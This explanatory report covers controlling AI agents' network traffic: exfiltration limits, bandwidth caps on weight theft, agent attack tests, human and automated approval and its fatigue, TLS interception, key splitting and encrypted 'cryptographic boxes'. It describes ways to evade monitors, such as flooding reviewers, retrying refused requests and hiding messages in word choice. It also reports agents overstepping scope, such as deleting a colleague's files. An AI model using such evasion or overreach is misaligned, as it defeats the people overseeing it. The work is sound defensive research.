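OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes also applying the mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in the Deep Research tool. If the system detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

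OpenAI claims only that the rule stops agents from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. The rule does not make the page trustworthy or remove hostile instructions from it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an outside researcher's assessment, calls the rule a significant improvement but finds that small amounts of information can still leak.

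### Limits on volume

A volume cap limits how much data can leave in a given time, regardless of what the data is or where it goes. The time a transfer needs is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

| Outbound cap | Time for 1 terabyte of weights | Time for a 10-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 8 microseconds |
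| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 80 seconds |

Ten kilobytes can hold about 1,700 words of English or a set of commands that damages someone else's computer, so even the lowest cap in the table does almost nothing to stop short harmful messages.

Better monitoring allows a looser cap because a thief has less time to move data before someone notices. To keep a full terabyte from leaving before detection, the cap can be no higher than about 3 megabits per second if detection takes 30 days, or about 93 megabits per second if it takes one day. The cap must apply to all outbound connections combined, since limiting each one separately would not limit the total.

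A gateway's cap on outgoing data must be high enough for the service's normal traffic. Suppose a service sends 1,000 answers a second, each of 4 kilobytes. It needs a cap of at least 32 megabits per second, which would let a thief send out a terabyte in just under three days. Using the whole allowance would crowd out every customer, however, and staff would notice at once. A thief might escape notice by using only 1 per cent of it, but the theft would then take about 290 days.

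When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced bandwidth limits on data leaving the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls. The company expected to lower the limits until even an intruder who had badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone detected the theft. A more immediate benefit was that staff had to learn what data was leaving internal systems to set any limit, and this improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

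In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still listed the limits first among its notable security controls. It described the weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying them would take several times as long as shown in the table. Anthropic did not intend its protections as a whole to stop nation-state attackers or insiders with regular access to the systems that process the weights.

Since then, Anthropic has put more emphasis on blocking traffic than on slowing it. At the end of August 2026, it reported that its computing clusters now refuse all outbound traffic by default. The 2025 report had presented bandwidth limits as a step towards air-gapped networks for the weights, in case those became necessary. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce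 productivity, and it planned to run some trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". Its August and October updates do not mention the bandwidth limits, and its two earlier reports give no figures for them, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing the weights would take.

### Filtering in current agent software

Many people run agents with much weaker network controls than these. In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared four open-source agents that users install on their own machines. OpenClaw, the most popular, had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub. IronClaw is a version rewritten for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a restricted container with its own gateway.

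The researchers installed each agent in a virtual machine with the recommended settings and restored a clean copy before every test. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the agent's own report. In the tests below, the attacker could send the agent messages. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials.

| Agent | Network filtering | Fetching an arbitrary web page | Sending unauthorised messages | Changing the configuration | Tampering with the log |
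|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| IronClaw | Partial | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Nanobot | None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| NemoClaw | Full | Failed | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |

IronClaw has an allowlist of web addresses, but it applies only to tools that run in the agent's own sandbox, so an attacker can bypass it by using a tool that runs outside the sandbox. NemoClaw puts the whole agent behind its gateway, and it was the only one of the four to stop the web request. NemoClaw's log was still open to tampering, so an investigator could not fully rely on it after an incident.

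The tests used default settings, which an expert could tighten. The results do not seem to depend much on the model. The main tests used an open Qwen model, and most of the attacks still worked when the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, though some needed rewording. The comparison left out commercial coding agents, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each use of the network, and Anthropic later added a sandbox that denies network access by default.

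None of the four agents stopped unauthorised messages, although their designers built them only to reply. NemoClaw probably failed for the same reason Anthropic identified with its own allowlist. The agent talks to its user through a messaging service, so the gateway has to permit that service's servers, which also deliver messages to every other account holder. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends also filtering which accounts each tool may contact.

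## Approving traffic: people, automated reviewers and delay

Rules cannot settle every request in advance. An agent may have a good reason to contact a site that is not on the allowlist, or to send data to one that is. For such cases, a gateway can include an approval step, where a person or an automated reviewer must approve traffic before it passes. The designer has to decide how much traffic each approval covers and who gives it.

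### From packets to sessions

The smallest unit a gateway could submit for approval is a packet. A one-megabyte web page fills about 700 packets, so a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost six hours to review the page. Most of that time would be wasted, because a packet is an arbitrary slice of a message. It might hold half a sentence, or part of a compressed image that no program can display without the earlier parts.

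The gateway has to rebuild a message before a person can judge it. It collects the packets, puts them in order, waits for any that are missing, decrypts the contents if it has the key, and undoes any compression. The reviewer can then see, for example, a request to upload a particular file to a particular account. The gateway must hold the whole message until the reviewer decides, because it cannot recall packets that have left. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends tying each review to the exact action. A gateway can do this by storing a digest of the approved message and refusing to send anything that does not match.

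Approving traffic in larger units takes fewer decisions, but each decision permits more. Suppose an agent reads 50 one-megabyte pages from five websites in one session, with one request per page.

| Unit of approval | Decisions | Time at 30 seconds each | What one approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet | 35,000 | 292 hours | A fragment with little meaning alone |
| Request | 50 | 25 minutes | One complete message |
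| Destination | 5 | 2.5 minutes | Any message to that site |
| Session | 1 | 30 seconds | Everything of the approved kind until the session ends |

A request is the smallest unit that a person can understand, but reviewing requests one at a time can miss their combined effect. For example, reading a customer's file and posting a summary on a public forum may each be fine, but doing one after the other leaks information from the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore recommends showing the reviewer the combined consequence.

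Approval by destination has the weakness Anthropic found in Cowork's allowlist, where one approved address gave access to every account behind it. It is still practical for sites an agent seldom visits. OpenAI (2026) lets its coding agent Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, the user can approve that action once or the same type of action for the session.

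Session-wide approval is convenient, but a product should be careful about offering it to users who repeatedly approve requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure, so their repeated approvals may have reflected tiredness more than trust.

A reviewer can also approve the agent's plan before work starts, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce the number of prompts. People seem to read plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably concern the design of the software, not its safety. Approving a plan does little to contain an agent unless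 the gateway checks that later requests stay within the plan.

### How long the queue becomes

A reviewer who averages 30 seconds per request can handle 120 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is W = 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. The average is 3 minutes at 100 arrivals an hour and 30 minutes at 118.

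An 18 per cent increase in requests, from 100 to 118 an hour, makes the wait ten times as long because it cuts the reviewer's idle time from ten minutes an hour to one. Requests come in bursts, and the reviewer can clear a burst only during time that would otherwise be idle. At 120 or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues.

A thousand requests an hour need at least nine reviewers, since eight can handle only 960. If the nine share one queue, the average time to a decision is about 64 seconds. If each has a separate queue, the average rises to nearly 7 minutes, because some reviewers sit idle while requests pile up for others. Running the service day and night in eight-hour shifts takes 27 people a day.

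An agent usually needs one reply before it can take the next step, so the delays add up. A task with 200 reviewed requests would spend 10 hours waiting if each request were delayed by 3 minutes, and more than four days if each were delayed by 30 minutes. The formula overstates the problem for a small, fixed number of agents. A waiting agent sends no new requests, so the agents slow to the reviewer's pace and the queue stops growing.

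Real reviewers often take much less than 30 seconds per decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. At that speed one reviewer could handle about 450 requests an hour, but these reviewers approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

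### Approval fatigue

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users had approved roughly 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which covered file changes and commands as well as network use. It also reported that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. By August the approval rate was 97 per cent. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

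Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

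The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. But other evidence supports the result. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36 per cent.

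Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61 per cent against 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that awareness causes carelessness. The results still suggest that training people about the risks will not be enough.

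User review can fail partly because prompts leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Network requests are similarly hard to judge when the prompt gives the address but not the data being sent.

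Sending more requests to a person may reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the model, safety rises at first as the gateway refers more requests, then falls once fatigue outweighs the benefit of the extra checks. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a malicious one. These results come from a model, not observed reviewers, but they fit the decline Anthropic measured. They are a reason to limit how many requests one agent can send to a person.

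### Fewer prompts and automated reviewers

Operators can reduce the number of prompts by making more actions safe enough to need no approval. Claude Code's sandbox has no network access by default, and the agent inside it can read files and change those in its project folder without asking. The number of prompts fell by 84 per cent when Anthropic introduced the sandbox. The same cut would reduce the queue above from 118 requests an hour to 19, and the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to about 36 seconds. Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

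An automated reviewer can take over many of the remaining decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks shell commands, web requests and other potentially damaging actions. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of web pages and files so that hostile text in them cannot reach the reviewer.

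The review has two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, it flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage is slower and reasons about each flagged action. It cut that share to 0.4 per cent, but also released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

After both stages, the reviewer caught about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user allowed while trying to help. The test included only 52 real cases, about nine of which got through, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. The reviewer missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, which are closer to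 what a gateway has to stop.

Newer results vary widely. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. People blocked only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex caught 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions.

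Outside researchers obtained much worse results on a harder test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents deliberately ambiguous tasks and recorded which out-of-scope actions their automated reviewers approved. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked 10 to 37 per cent of authorised actions.

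In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person with only the same information would also have struggled to catch these actions.

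When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the share of out-of-scope actions that the reviewers approved fell to between 8 and 26 per cent. They took the rules from the test's answer key, so users writing their own would probably do less well. For a gateway, the equivalent is to state which sites, accounts and data each task may involve. Even with the rules added, Codex's reviewer in one run rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

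### A million requests, a hundred of them harmful

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate reviewer stops are harmless. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the reviewer catches 83 per cent of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It catches 83 harmful requests and lets 17 pass. It also stops 9,999 harmless ones, so about one in 121 stopped requests is harmful.

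The 1 per cent and the number of harmful requests are assumptions. The other rows in this table use the error rates Anthropic measured for its reviewer.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of stopped requests | Time for a person to check all stopped requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% caught, 1% false alarms | 17 | 9,999 | 1 in 121 | 84 hours |
| Anthropic's two stages: 83% caught, 0.4% false alarms | 17 | about 4,000 | 1 in 49 | 34 hours |
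| Anthropic's first stage alone: 93.4% caught, 8.5% false alarms | 7 | about 85,000 | 1 in 900 | 709 hours |

An operator might want a person to check the stopped requests and release the harmless ones, but this could undo most of the benefit. If the person refused only 13.6 per cent of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, 72 of the 83 stopped requests would go through, bringing the total to 89 out of 100. A person who knows that an automated reviewer has raised an alarm may pay more attention, but this effect is likely to fade after a hundred false alarms in a row.

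For one group in Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer let through eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46 per cent of those seven, doing no better than the group that reviewed everything. However, the actions were fairly mild. One was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow.

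Letting the refusal stand and returning it to the agent is safer, and the agent can often find another way to do the task. OpenAI gave an illustrative example of 10,000 Codex actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 without approval, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person reviewing all 720 at 30 seconds each would have needed six hours.

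The number of refusals also needs a limit, because an agent that can keep trying may eventually succeed. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

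### Which decisions to leave to people

Accountability is one reason to keep people involved. If an agent publishes a confidential document, the organisation can ask the person who approved it for an explanation, and that person could have refused. People may also know things missing from the request, such as who owns a set of files. When Anthropic made automated review the default in August 2026, it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

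Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept the need for human oversight but argue that current agents undermine it. Developers leave users to check an agent's work without giving them the means, and long use of automation erodes the skills they need for checking. On this view, a person who approves hundreds of requests a day is formally accountable but has little real control.

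Fixed limits, such as a sandbox with no network access, do not rely on a reviewer who might tire, fall behind or be persuaded by the AI. They also work when someone has fooled the user. In Anthropic's February exercise, the employee would quite possibly have approved the upload of the credentials as well. An automated reviewer is weaker here because it relies on judgement. Trębacz and colleagues warn that theirs does not guarantee security or defend against a model that hides its intentions.

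The main drawbacks of fixed limits are that they block legitimate work nobody foresaw and that someone has to write them. Commercial agents give users little help with writing them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents in the early summer of 2026 and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could neither inspect nor control.

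Ordinary users may not be the right people to write the limits. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so they were still prompted. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who approved every action. Administrators who know the systems are better placed to decide what an agent may never do.

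The evidence favours fixed limits for most traffic and automated review for requests that the limits cannot settle. People should decide only the few requests whose consequences would be serious and hard to reverse, such as publishing data or changing a live system. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request can handle 12 an hour, and if six arrive each hour, the average time to a decision is ten minutes. To test whether reviewers are still paying attention, operators can use the method from Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a dangerous request that the gateway will never send.

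## Encryption boundaries: who can read what

A reviewer can judge a message only if it is readable, but most traffic leaves an AI's sandbox encrypted. Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the right key. An encryption boundary is the point past which only a key holder can read the data, so whether the AI, the gateway or an approver can read it depends on which of them has the key.

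The term "encryption boundary" covers three very different designs. In interception, the gateway holds the keys and reads everything the agent exchanges with a website. In release by decryption, data stays encrypted until an approver decrypts it. In homomorphic boxing, the AI runs in encrypted form on a computer whose owner cannot see what the AI is doing.

### Interception at the gateway

Web encryption protects messages in transit but, as Hayes (2012) points out, conceals nothing from the recipient, who has the key. A gateway along the route that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can see the destination's numeric address, the size and timing of the packets and usually the site's name, but not what the agent posted there.

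A website's owner keeps a private key on the server and publishes the matching public key in a certificate. This file also contains the site's name and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls the name. Every computer has a list of authorities it trusts. When the agent's program opens a secure connection, it checks the certificate's signature, name and expiry date, and the site signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the private key. The two sides then swap values from which both can calculate the same session key, which they use to encrypt the rest of the conversation. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange should not be able to calculate the session key.

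To read this traffic, the operator creates a private certificate authority, gives the gateway its signing key and adds the authority to the sandbox's trusted list. Fetching a documentation page then takes five steps:

1. The agent's program tries to connect to the site, and the gateway answers in the site's place.
2. The gateway opens its own encrypted connection to the real site and checks the site's certificate.
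3. The gateway creates a second certificate with the site's name and the gateway's own public key, and signs it as the private authority.
4. The program accepts this certificate because the sandbox trusts the private authority.
5. The gateway decrypts each request with one session key, checks it, and encrypts it again with the other. It handles replies the same way in reverse.

The program never sees the site's real certificate, so a gateway that doesn't check certificates properly exposes every agent behind it to impostor sites. Some programs accept only one specific certificate for a service and stop working when the gateway intercepts their connections. The operator has to block or exempt these programs, and each exemption creates a route the gateway cannot read. Even after the gateway decrypts a connection, a file inside may have its own encryption. A cautious operator blocks anything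 the gateway cannot interpret, including some legitimate files.

Interception also concentrates secrets in the gateway, because passwords, source code and customer records pass through its memory in readable form. If 500 sandboxes each handle one customer's data, an intruder in the gateway can steal from all 500 customers, while an intruder in a sandbox can steal from only one. Anyone who copied the signing key could impersonate any website to every sandbox that trusts the private authority.

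Operators can keep the signing key in a hardware module that signs certificates without letting anyone copy the key, although an intruder who controls the gateway can still use the module to sign certificates. Operators can also avoid logging full messages and ensure that only the sandboxes trust the private authority. Anthropic keeps passwords out of the sandbox by having the gateway attach them to requests. This makes the gateway an even more attractive target, but it is probably still a better place for passwords than the sandbox, because the sandbox runs whatever code the agent writes.

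### Release by decryption

Suppose an AI in an isolated cluster writes a report. Equipment outside the sandbox encrypts the report with an approver's public key and stores it. Anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but decrypting it requires the private key, so a thief who copies the storage disks gets only ciphertext. The approver decrypts the report on a separate machine, reads it and decides whether to release it. The same method can control inbound data. Staff load an encrypted archive into the cluster, and the approver decrypts individual documents as tasks require them.

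A digital signature gives the gateway proof of each decision. The approver's device creates a short record containing a digest of the exact message, the permitted destination, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses. It signs the record with the approver's private signing key. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key and compares every item with the message it is about to send. Without the destination, someone could send an approved message to the wrong place, and without the unique number they could send it repeatedly. A valid signature proves only that the device signed the record. The approver may not have read the message, or malicious software may have shown a different one on the screen.

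The AI's environment should hold no private keys. Code in the sandbox could use a decryption key to open documents that nobody had released, or a signing key to approve its own requests. Public keys are safe to share, but the gateway must keep its list of approvers' public keys where the agent cannot edit it, because anyone who can replace a key on that list can become an approver.

A sole key holder might lose the key, sell it or be tricked into revealing it, so operators can split a key among several people. In *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, Terrisse (2026) explains a standard method that uses points on a line. If the key is 42 and all arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 100, the person splitting the key picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates 42 + 17x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The three holders receive 59, 76 and 93. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find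 the key, 42, at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one line passes through that holder's point. Using a curve that takes three points to determine would require three holders.

If the holders combine their shares on one machine, that machine briefly has the whole key. Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting each holder carry out part of the decryption separately. *FHE can't save us* (2024), an essay on encrypting AI systems, suggests giving shares to representatives of different nations or institutions. It argues that a single key holder would control whether and when a superintelligent system entered the world.

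Splitting a key protects better against theft than against inattention. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. Suppose five equally inattentive people each hold a share of the key, and any three can release data. If they decide independently, at least three will approve 98 per cent of dangerous releases, which is worse than relying on one of them. Requiring all five would reduce the figure to 48 per cent, but one absent holder could then block every release.

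### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Approvers and gateways have to decrypt data to work with it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme in which a worker without the key can compute any function of the data and get an encrypted result.

A toy encryption scheme in *What I Found Trying to Build FHE from One-Time Pads* (2026) encrypts a number by adding a secret key. With a key of 5, the number 1 becomes 6 and 2 becomes 7. A worker who sees only 6 and 7 can add them to get 13. The key holder subtracts 5 twice, once for each number, and gets 3, the correct sum.

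The toy scheme does not work for multiplication. The worker would calculate 6 × 7 = 42, but the correct answer is 2. The excess of 40 is 5 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 5 × 5, which depends on the original numbers, so the key holder cannot remove it with the key alone. The scheme is also insecure, because anyone who guesses the key can read everything.

A scheme that handles both addition and multiplication can run any program, because programs reduce to simple operations on ones and zeros. Gentry's scheme does both. Its ciphertexts contain small random errors that hide the data, and the errors grow with each operation. The worker refreshes the ciphertext before the errors become too large, using a step called bootstrapping, which runs the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with a smaller error. Bootstrapping makes long computations possible, but it takes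 a lot of computing power.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

Cryptographers developed fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to protect a customer's data from an untrusted computer. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed using it to contain an untrusted AI. The operator encrypts the AI's code and any data it needs, then runs it on a computer well isolated from the private key. The AI can process its inputs normally, but everything it produces is ciphertext.

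After a set time, the operator deletes the AI. A checking program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, examines the encrypted output without decrypting it, and the operator decrypts a single bit showing whether the output passed. If it failed, the operator decrypts nothing more. In Christiano's main example, the AI must produce the code of a new AI that is "certifiably friendly", meaning a program can verify that the new AI is safe for humanity. If the new AI passes, it also runs under encryption, and the operator decrypts only its output.

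If the AI could affect the outside world in any detectable way, an observer could tell its run apart from that of a harmless program, which would amount to breaking the encryption. The guarantee therefore covers heat, radio waves and the other covert channels that an air-gapped facility has to block with shielding.

Most criticism in the discussion below the proposal concerned the arbiter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and that the AI could be required to supply the proof. The arbiter may reject good answers, but it must never accept a bad one, since the AI would search for cases the arbiter gets wrong. Christiano conceded that the weak point was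 the test of friendliness, not the encryption.

The proposal is more convincing for problems whose answers a simple program can check. Christiano's example was finding a short formula that correctly predicts some physical data. An arbiter for such a problem can be simple enough to verify with existing methods, and it receives only a fixed-length string from the AI. Other commenters suggested using several arbiters. If two each had a 50 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the AI would have only a 25 per cent chance of being able to fool both. One sceptic answered that nobody could know whether the flaws were independent, which the calculation assumes. The same difficulty weakens the case for stacking 30 containment measures.

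Another commenter argued that the AI might signal by pausing and resuming its computation, as in Morse code. The reply was that an encrypted program cannot pause, because the computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the hidden values are. This is a good answer for the machine that runs the AI, but the machine that holds the private key still needs protection, since its radio emissions or timing could reveal the key.

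People are harder to constrain, because an operator who sees "fail" may be curious enough to decrypt the output anyway. Christiano hoped to destroy the full key and keep a restricted one that could open only approved outputs, but admitted that existing encryption schemes did not provide for this. In a much later reply, Christiano still considered the cryptography sound but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

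### How slow an encrypted AI would be

In 2010 Christiano guessed that each ordinary processor operation would need about 300 encrypted ones, and that a program might run "a couple billion times slower" on dedicated hardware. He thought focused research might reduce the slowdown to 100 times. *FHE can't save us* puts the current slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. These are estimates for computing in general, not timings of a language model.

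| Slowdown | Basis | Time for an answer that normally takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times | Hope for future hardware in *FHE can't save us* | 2 to 17 minutes |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 times | Current estimate in *FHE can't save us* | 3 hours to 116 days |
| 2 billion times | Guess by Christiano in 2010 | About 630 years |

Training would be affected more. At the lowest current estimate, a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost $100 billion. *FHE can't save us* expresses doubt that any laboratory would willingly pay even ten times the normal price.

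The essay's figures are not entirely consistent. It gives about nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers. Multiplying unencrypted ones takes nanoseconds, so the slowdown is a factor of billions, far above the essay's own upper estimate. Some of the gap may arise because certain schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them together. In the essay's formula, the amount of computation also doubles with every sequential step, which looks wrong because bootstrapping exists to prevent that kind of growth. The conclusion that FHE is far too slow for training a frontier model doesn't depend on the formula.

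The structure of language models makes them a little easier to run under encryption. An encrypted program cannot reveal which part of memory it needs, so the computer may have to process all of it at every step. A commenter on Christiano's proposal calculated that this alone could slow a program with 500 megabytes of memory by a factor of 500 million, but noted that a neural network largely avoids the problem because its connections are fixed in advance. But many current models save computation by using only some of their weights for each word, and they would lose that saving under encryption.

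Terrisse proposes replacing FHE with secure multi-party computation, in which several people jointly run a program that none of them can read. It uses the same lines as the key-splitting example. Three people hold shares of 42 (59, 76 and 93) and shares of a second secret, 10 (15, 20 and 25). Each person adds their own two shares, which gives 74, 96 and, after wrapping round, 17. These points lie on a line whose value at zero is 52, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplying shares produces a curve that takes three points to reconstruct, so the participants must exchange messages to turn it back into a line before they continue.

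Terrisse's demonstration, a grid of simple cells that change according to fixed rules, ran only three times slower than normal. This is weak evidence about the speed of a large model, where the participants would have to exchange enormous amounts of data. The method also fails if two of the three participants secretly pool their shares. But it doesn't rely on unproven mathematics, because even the most powerful computer could learn nothing about the secret from a single share.

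Neither method suits an agent that uses the internet. A website cannot answer a request it cannot read, so the operator would have to decrypt every outgoing request and lose the guarantee each time.

### After decryption

Encryption hides a message from people without the key, but whoever decrypts it receives everything in it. The intercepting gateway, the approver and the operator of a cryptographic box all eventually receive readable output from a system that is not fully trusted.

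The risk depends partly on how much freedom the AI has in choosing its answer. If a problem has only one correct answer and the arbiter checks it, the AI can choose only whether to give it. If 1,024 answers would pass, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Christiano returned to this problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, where he imagines a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter. Even a single pass-or-fail bit gives the genie some influence, since it can refuse to help. If the operator runs the box 1,000 times, up to 1,000 bits can come out.

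Ordinary prose leaves far more room for hidden data. If a 1,000-word report has 200 places where either of two words would do, the AI's word choices could carry 200 bits, more than the 128 bits in a common type of encryption key. If the AI and a recipient shared a secret, those choices could look like normal variation in style. To detect them reliably, a filter would have to break the cipher used to hide the message. Strong cryptography can therefore hide a message from the filter as well as protect a boundary.

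Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to outputs to remove hidden messages. A gateway could do this by having another program reword each report, which would scramble any message hidden in the word choices. Rewording would not remove a message carried by the choice of facts, and it could introduce errors into text that has to be exact, such as program code. It also doesn't help when the harmful content is in plain view, such as a program flaw that reviewers miss or a report that persuades its reader to do something unwise. Babcock and colleagues also describe a heavy form of containment, in which the limits on output are meant to keep messages too simple to manipulate anyone.

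### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

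The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would need, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts a statement in which three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat with a notice in which the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if attacks currently take substantial resources but are likely to improve. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers do expect attacks to improve.

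The consequences for an AI's network boundary would depend on which kind of algorithm failed. If attackers could forge signatures, they could create false certificates and approvals that a gateway would accept. Operators can prevent this by replacing the signature algorithm before it is broken. If attackers could recover session keys, they could also read traffic they had recorded years earlier, and replacing the algorithm would not protect those recordings. Operators should therefore switch to new algorithms early for model weights and other secrets that stay useful for a long time.

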